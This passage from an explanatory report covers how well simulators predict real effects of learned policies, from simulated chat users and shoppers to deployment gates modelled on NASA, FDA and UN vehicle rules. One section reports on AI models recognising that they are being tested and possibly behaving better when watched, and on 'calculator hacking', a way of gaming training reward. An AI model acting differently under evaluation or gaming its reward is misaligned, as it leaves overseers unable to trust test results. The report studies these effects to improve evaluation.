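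Training against the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. People preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so any advantage was too small to detect. The assistant trained against the WildChat-based user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original and 57.3% of those with the role-play-trained assistant, and both intervals exclude 50%.

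Testing each assistant against other simulated users gave an early warning:

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with WildChat-based user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat-based | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat-based, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Tests with the role-playing user barely separated the two trained assistants, while tests with the other two users ranked them as people did. Suh and colleagues suggest such tests as a practical stand-in for human trials. Tests with the unfamiliar users still showed a gain of about 12 points for the role-play-trained assistant that people did not notice, possibly because the same two judges scored every conversation. The tests would therefore not expose an assistant that had learned to produce what those judges score highly.

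The WildBench benchmark uses neither the simulated user nor those judges. Each assistant writes the last reply in 1,024 real conversations, and other language models grade it against a checklist. The role-play-trained assistant beat the original 55.4% of the time, and the WildChat-trained one beat it 68.4% of the time. This ranking matched the one from people, but both margins over the original were larger.

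On the same benchmark, using a larger, more capable model as the role-playing user brought no significant improvement, but enlarging the WildChat-based user raised its assistant's win rate over the original from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more representative.

The human trial covered only writing. It tested one small assistant per simulated user, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. The WildChat-based simulated user learned from people's replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people may reply differently to a much better assistant. Data collected under an old policy usually has this weakness.

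### One production test of simulated shoppers

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated policy effects with a production A/B test, in which a large Asian shopping platform ranked products by a different rule for each of two groups of customers. The simulated shoppers were language models that looked at product pages and chose among 13 actions, such as scrolling, clicking and buying. The researchers assigned 5,000 simulated shoppers to each ranking rule and divided the simulated change in click rate by the real one, so a ratio of 1 would be a perfect forecast.

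| Simulator | Error in click rate, single visits (points) | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 0.3 | 0.713 |
| Customer-R1 | 2.3 | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 2.8 | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 10.5 | 0.020 |
| STA | 10.8 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, without special training | – | 0.004 |
| GPT-6-Sol | – | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | – | 2.154 |

Customer-R1 did well on other tests but reproduced less than a fifth of the policy effect. Annotators who tried to pick the fake from one of its shopping trips and a real one answered "unsure" 47% of the time. Its click rate on recorded single visits was also nearly right. However, a simulated shopper that clicked on a fixed share of products, whatever they were, would match the average click rate perfectly and predict no effect from any ranking rule. STA had a much larger click-rate error than Customer-R1 on single visits but reproduced more of the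 effect. When the researchers linked several visits by the same customer, though, STA's click-rate error was the smallest of all.

OPTD, which Zhao and colleagues developed, came closest. Its ratio of 0.713 is encouraging but weak evidence of predictivity, because it comes from a single pair of policies. OPTD might understate every effect by about 29%, which a team could correct for, or it might err by a different amount each time. The direction of the effect doesn't help settle this, because all eight simulators predicted it correctly, including the one with a ratio of 0.004.

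Luck is also hard to rule out. Suppose eight simulators had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation as large as the real effect. Each would be nearly useless for this decision, but there would be an 87% chance that at least one came as close to the real effect as OPTD did. OPTD's good results on other measures make pure luck less likely. A stronger test would use many pairs of policies, including some where the new policy had no effect or did harm. It would also include policies optimized against the simulated shoppers, since neither ranking rule in this test was optimized that way.

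### When the model recognises the test

If the policy being tested is also a capable language model, it may infer that it is in a test and behave differently. Developers would then measure behavior somewhat different from what people will see in deployment, even if the simulated user is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no consequences.

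IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model), which reported that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Such a rise could make a new model look better behaved than it is. Suppose two models misbehave in 2% of the conversations they believe are real and 0.5% of those they believe are tests. If the old model recognises 72% of tests and the new one 80%, their measured rates are 0.92% and 0.80%. The new model's measured rate is 13% lower, although both models would misbehave in 2% of conversations with real users if they believed all of those conversations were real.

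So far, recognising a test seems to change a model's behaviour only modestly. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signals of being in a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became slightly more common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. A model can recognise a test without acting on it, so a high recognition rate alone does not invalidate a result.

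OpenAI has tried to remove the clues that a conversation is a test by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all the tasks in conventional tests. The method needs no simulated user, but it cannot show how the real user would have answered the new reply.

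The researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after release. In 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so 7 times. Replay did less well against a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average.

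Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. The error came mainly from a mismatch between the replay software and the live system. Williams and colleagues estimate that with an exact copy of the live system, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

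## What evidence should gate deployment?

Every method described so far, including OpenAI's replay method, can miss some errors, so a team needs several of them. The team should also decide beforehand which results would stop a deployment. A deployment gate is a set of such requirements that a policy must meet before the team extends its use. Regulators and engineering bodies already have similar rules for simulations.

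### When existing rules accept simulation as evidence

Most of these rules require more evidence for a simulation if a decision depends on it heavily or if a wrong decision would do serious harm. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), a project rates the simulation's influence on a decision and the consequence of getting that decision wrong. A grid combines the two ratings to show whether the project should follow all 43 of the standard's requirements, may use its discretion, or has no pressing need to follow them.

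| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling (no other evidence) | No need | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | No need | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Moderate | No need | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Minor | No need | No need | No need | Discretion | Discretion |
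| Negligible | No need | No need | No need | No need | Discretion |

NASA suggests, as an example, treating a cost impact above 5% of a programme's budget as moderate and one above 15% as catastrophic. Suppose a factory has tested a dispatching policy only in simulation, and a wrong choice would cost 7% of its budget. The simulation's influence is controlling and the consequence is moderate, so the full standard would apply. With some test data from the real plant, the influence would drop to minor and there would be no pressing need to apply it. A team can therefore meet such a rule either by validating its simulator more thoroughly or by relying on it less.

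NASA grades validation from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires only a sound conceptual model. At level 2, important outputs match data from a similar system, and at level 3 they match the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 requires every output to match the real system in its operating environment, at test points that span everything the system does or is intended to do. Suppose a factory simulator has been tested only under first-in-first-out scheduling. If reviewers count the situations a learned policy would create as part of the intended operation, the simulator falls short of level 4, however well it fits the records.

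A separate grade covers how the project uses the simulation, and it drops to 1 if the use differs greatly from earlier ones. Searching for a policy is a new use for a simulator that engineers have only used to forecast next month's waits. NASA advises against combining the grades, so a good validation grade cannot make up for a low grade on use. The minimum criterion for a match between simulation and data is weak, though, because their uncertainty intervals need only overlap. Scarce data widen the intervals and make overlap easier, so a project should set a stricter criterion.

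Medical regulators use a similar rating, which comes from *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) known as V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in its November 2023 guidance, and its webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024) explains the guidance step by step. A manufacturer first states a precise question, such as whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load, and how the model will help answer it. The manufacturer then rates model risk by combining the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision, and matches the rigour of each test to that risk. A bench experiment, for example, could test one sample, several,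 or a statistically meaningful number. FDA recommends that manufacturers justify the plan and ask the agency for feedback before carrying it out.

Software in a medical device has less influence when a clinician weighs its output with other information than when the output alone determines the treatment. By the same reasoning, a dispatching policy that advises a planner has less influence than one that moves lots by itself, provided the planner really checks the advice.

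The device guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes pure machine learning. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), an international guideline for medicines, includes machine learning. Under M15, a model that is the sole support for a decision generally has high influence, and the rating of consequences depends on both the severity and the likelihood of harm.

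Rules for automated vehicles combine simulation with other tests. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case, and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports a separate proposal from that month that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Negotiators are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules, but GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels and safety margins among the unsettled issues.

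The EU's own approval rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), set criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains and require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. The safety requirement includes a comparator, because the regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

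NASA's and FDA's risk ratings use influence and consequence, which do not depend on how a team found the design it wants to approve. A dispatching rule proposed by a planner could therefore get the same rating as the best of 10,000 policies from a search. But in the earlier example, searching over 10,000 policies overstated the winner's gain by about 7 points, so a gate for learned policies should also account for how hard the team searched and in which simulator.

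A NASA handbook (2026) recommends that when an AI model serves as all or part of a simulation, its users test it on validation data independent of its training data. The handbook covers AI that predicts how a real system will respond, whereas a policy chooses actions, but a team could adapt the principle. The simulator serves the role of training data for the policy, so a score from that simulator should not count as independent evidence for deployment.

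### A gate in seven steps

The steps in this gate run roughly from cheap and safe to expensive and risky. Each has a result that stops the process:

| Step | Errors it can detect | Result that stops the process | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claim | A weak comparator or a gain too small to matter | Nobody can agree on the comparator or the minimum gain | How the policy performs |
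| Artifact audit | A gain that depends on something the real system lacks | The gain disappears after correction, or nobody can explain it | Errors that nobody thought to look for |
| Fresh conditions and a second model | Lucky runs, overfitting, faults in one program | The advantage falls below the minimum | Errors that both models share |
| Paired real trials | The simulator's error on this policy in the situations tried | A real advantage clearly below the minimum, or a breach of a safety limit | Rare failures and slow effects |
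| Shadow operation | Late data, impossible choices, unfamiliar situations | Too many impossible or unsafe proposals | The effects of actions not taken |
| Randomised limited release | Any error that lowers the real advantage at that scale | An advantage clearly below the minimum, or a breach of a safety limit | Effects at full scale or under later conditions |
| Monitoring with rollback | Drift, faults and sudden losses | A measurement crosses its limit | Whether the policy still beats the old one, unless the old one still runs somewhere |

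Suppose a plant hopes a learned dispatching policy will raise real throughput by 2%. It might claim in writing that, at the past year's loads and product mixes, the policy raises daily throughput by at least 1% over its current rules, without increasing the share of lots that finish more than a day late. The plant should base that minimum on its finances. If each percentage point is worth €400,000 a year and the policy costs €300,000 a year to run, it breaks even at 0.75%. Planners should tune the existing rules about as carefully as the developers tuned the policy, because a better baseline can remove most of a simulated advantage, as Khilji and colleagues found.

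The artifact audit follows the diagnostic sequence described earlier, from logging unfamiliar states to retraining in a corrected simulator. Next, someone outside the development team should choose the fresh conditions, control the second simulator, and run the frozen policy once. If the policy fails and the developers keep resubmitting new versions, they are using the gate to search for a policy that passes. If a worthless policy has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 worthless versions passes is 51%, assuming the attempts are independent. The team should therefore record every attempt, use new conditions each time, and tighten the threshold as attempts accumulate.

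Real trials paired with simulated ones measure how wrong the simulator is about this policy, and SureSim's correction can reduce the number of real trials needed. Badithela and colleagues report that most robotics studies test a policy in only about 20 to 40 real trials. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, running 30 trials of each estimates the 10-point difference with a standard error of 12 points. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 350 trials per policy.

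Running both policies from the same starting arrangements can reduce the number of trials needed. If the new policy succeeds where the old one fails in 15% of arrangements, and the reverse happens in 5%, about 150 pairs are enough. A factory cannot replay a day, but it can compare similar production lines or test single departures from the old rule. The trials should include situations where the simulated advantage is large, because a simulation artifact would matter most there. If the team chooses such situations more often than they occur in use, it must reweight the results before estimating the average advantage.

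### What shadow operation leaves out

In shadow operation, the new policy receives live data and records what it would do, while the old policy stays in control. This can reveal late sensor data, software that is too slow, or a policy that chooses lots that are on hold. It also shows how often the two policies disagree. Where decisions do not affect one another, the share of disagreements limits the possible gain, as in the earlier bounds for recorded data.

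Shadow operation does not reveal the effects of actions that nobody took. In the three-lot example, the shadow policy would choose lot B at hour 0 while the plant started lot A. Five hours later, the plant would start B with the mask in place. The log would show a disagreement, but not that B would have waited five hours if the policy had been in control. The team could catch this particular error by having the plant's live systems check whether each proposed action could start immediately.

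Shadow operation also doesn't test the new policy in the situations its own actions would create. When the two policies disagree, the plant follows the old one, so a new policy whose early choices would cause congestion two days later can look faultless throughout a month of shadow operation.

Some systems can carry out both policies' actions, as when a video service compresses the same stored clip with each policy. A factory can process each lot only once, so shadow operation there can check whether the learned policy is ready for a trial but cannot measure its advantage.

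### How long a randomised release takes

A limited release puts the new policy in control of a small part of the system, at randomly chosen places or times, so that differences in load, staff and product mix affect the comparison only by chance. A cautious team would first use the new policy for a few days, which limits the harm but provides little information. With ten days under each policy and a daily standard deviation of 10%, the difference has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a disastrous drop in performance, but not to distinguish a 2% gain from noise.

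The number of independent days needed under each policy is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of daily results and $\delta$ is the gain to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. For a 2% gain and daily variation of 10%,

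$$n = 2 \times 2.80^2 \times \left(\frac{10}{2}\right)^2 = 392.$$

One plant would therefore need a total of 784 days, more than two years. The number of days is proportional to the square of the ratio of variation to gain, so a 4% gain would require 98 days per policy and a 1% gain about 1,570. If a team plans its trial around a simulated gain of 4% and the real gain is 2%, the trial will be a quarter of the necessary length.

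Even the 392 days show only that the policy is better than the old one. The standard error is then 0.71 points, so a measured gain of 2% has a 95% interval from 0.6% to 3.4%. This interval excludes zero but includes gains below the plant's 1% minimum. If the true gain is 2%, showing reliably that it exceeds 1% means detecting a one-point margin, which again takes about 1,570 days per policy.

The formula also assumes that days are independent, but a backlog on Monday affects Tuesday. Suppose results on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day of separation. If each policy runs in one unbroken stretch, it needs about three times as many days, or nearly 1,200.

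Pairing can shorten the trial. Suppose the plant has two similar production lines, and each day a coin toss decides which one uses the new policy. Late deliveries and absent staff affect both lines, so they partly cancel in the daily difference. If the two lines' results have a correlation of $\rho$, the trial takes $392(1-\rho)$ paired days, which is about 78 when $\rho$ is 0.8 but still 392 when the results are uncorrelated.

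The team must also decide when it will look at the results. If it tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a result is significant, a policy that performs the same as the baseline has about a 14% chance of appearing better or worse. Badithela and colleagues point to sequential methods for comparing robot policies, which remain valid whenever the researchers stop and can reduce the number of real trials. A breach of a safety limit should stop testing regardless of the statistical results.

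### Switchbacks and interference

The coin toss between production lines gives a fair comparison only if one line's policy does not affect the other line. Statisticians call such an effect interference. If the lines share masks and the new policy reserves them early, its line might produce 3% more while the other produces 3% less. The trial would show a gain of 6 percentage points although the plant's total output had not changed. The same problem arises when bidders compete for the same advertising space, as in Alibaba's test.

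A switchback design avoids this by putting the whole system under one policy at a time and switching between policies at random or balanced intervals. DiDi used three-hour periods, and the cooling trials alternated days. The difficulty is carryover, because each period begins in the state the previous policy left.

Carryover can make a new policy look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the new policy is no more productive, but leaves the slowest jobs for later. If the policies alternate daily, the new one completes 102% of a normal day's output, and the old one, which inherits the slow jobs, completes 98%. The trial shows a gain of about 4%. If the plant used only the new policy, it would eventually have to do the slow jobs under that policy, and the gain would disappear.

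Using longer periods and discarding the data just after each switch reduces this bias. If lots spend about two days in the plant, the team could switch weekly and discard the first two days of each week. Each policy would then need about 78 weeks to collect 392 usable days, so the trial would take three years instead of just over two. Very short periods mean discarding a larger share of the data, but with very long ones there are few switches, and a change of season or product mix could favour one policy.

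A company with many sites can randomise whole sites instead. This contains interference within each site, but machines at the same site tend to have similar results, so the trial needs more machines. If each site has 50 machines and 5% of the variation in their output is between sites, the trial needs $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$ times as many machines as it would if they were randomised individually. The design still does not account for interference between sites, which could occur if they compete for the same suppliers.

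### Monitoring and rollback

The real system may still drift after a successful release, so the team needs a rollback rule that specifies the measurement to watch, its limit, who acts, and how quickly the old policy must be back in control. The team also has to keep the old policy in working order and rehearse the switch. A rollback cannot undo harm that has already happened, so it is better suited to problems like late lots than to injuries.

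An alarm on weekly throughput could catch a serious fault, but it would not detect the loss of a 2% advantage. With daily variation of 10%, the weekly average has a standard deviation of 3.8%. An alarm set two standard deviations below normal would go off when throughput fell by about 7.5%, and would give at least one false alarm in most years. An alarm set at three standard deviations would give a false alarm in only about 7% of years, but throughput would have to fall by about 11% to trigger it.

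The company can check whether the advantage persists only if it keeps using the old policy somewhere. If it does so on a random 10% of days, detecting a 2% advantage takes about 2,180 days, or six years, at one plant. Fifty plants with independent results could do it in 44 days. With a single plant, the company will probably be able to detect large losses but not confirm a small continuing gain. Bounded experiments with other actions, which Parikh and colleagues studied, can also show whether drift has made a different policy better.

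A policy retrained after an alarm is a new policy and should pass through the gate again. The team can reuse the claim and test equipment, but the old field results do not measure the new policy's advantage. A policy that retrains itself every night changes too often to complete a two-year trial, so the trial has to assess the whole retraining procedure, with limits on how far any night's update may change the policy's actions.

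### Can simulation ever be enough?

Some engineers think simulation is sufficient where real trials are dangerous or failures are rare. Others think only randomised field evidence can show that a policy has an advantage. Rawat describes a difference in research cultures that may partly explain this disagreement. Reinforcement learning researchers usually have a simulator and can generate millions of runs, so their main constraint is computing time. Economists mostly work with records of choices that people made for their own reasons, so they worry about whether the data can identify an effect.

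The case for simulation is strongest when the harm is rare. If a policy has no serious accident in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its accident rate is about $3/n$ per trial. Even if the plant's 392 days under the new policy passed without an accident, that would be compatible with a rate of nearly three a year. Showing that accidents happen less than once in ten years would take about 30 accident-free years. A simulator can test a policy in thousands of dangerous situations in an afternoon, including some that nobody could ethically stage.

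Sometimes a real trial is impossible. NASA tried out its standard on projects including a model of the Mars Science Laboratory's powered descent, which engineers could not rehearse on Mars. FDA notes that models of implant heating in MRI scanners are very difficult to validate with clinical data, so manufacturers can use bench experiments instead. For automated vehicles, the European Commission proposed in April 2026 to allow virtual confirmatory tests if they stayed within the toolchain's scope and capability, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

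Those who insist on field evidence reply that a simulator covers only the dangers its builders know about. A simulated accident rate is the sum, over all simulated situations, of how often each occurs times how often the policy fails in it. If a simulated vehicle crashes in 2% of emergency stops on ice, and such stops occur once in 10,000 trips, they add two crashes per million trips to the simulated rate. If the stops are really five times as common, the correct figure is ten. A situation missing from the simulator adds nothing to the simulated rate. More runs cannot correct either error. The objection is stronger for a learned policy, because training may have steered it towards situations where the simulator underestimates the danger.

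The deployment gate should test safety and superiority separately, because keeping harm within a limit is different from getting a better result than the comparator. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the UN's draft regulation asked for driving at least as safe as that of a competent and careful human driver. A vehicle could meet that standard without being any safer than such a driver. A factory policy could raise throughput by 2% and still occasionally start a machine while someone was repairing it. No gain in throughput should compensate for a breach of a safety limit.

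A simulation can be good evidence that a policy is unsafe. One simulated crash justifies stopping deployment if engineers confirm that its cause exists in the real system. Simulation can also support a limited safety claim if field data show how often dangerous situations occur and physical tests confirm how the system behaves in them. For a Mars landing, that may be the best evidence available, and refusing to act on it would mean never landing, but it would not show that one landing policy is 2% better than another.

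Trials are rarely impossible for outcomes that occur every day, such as throughput or energy use, but they may be too expensive. A plant that cannot spend two years on a trial could reasonably adopt a policy on weaker evidence if the policy has passed the safety checks, costs little to run and is easy to reverse. The plant would be taking a chance on the policy, and it should not report the simulated gain as an improvement it has achieved.
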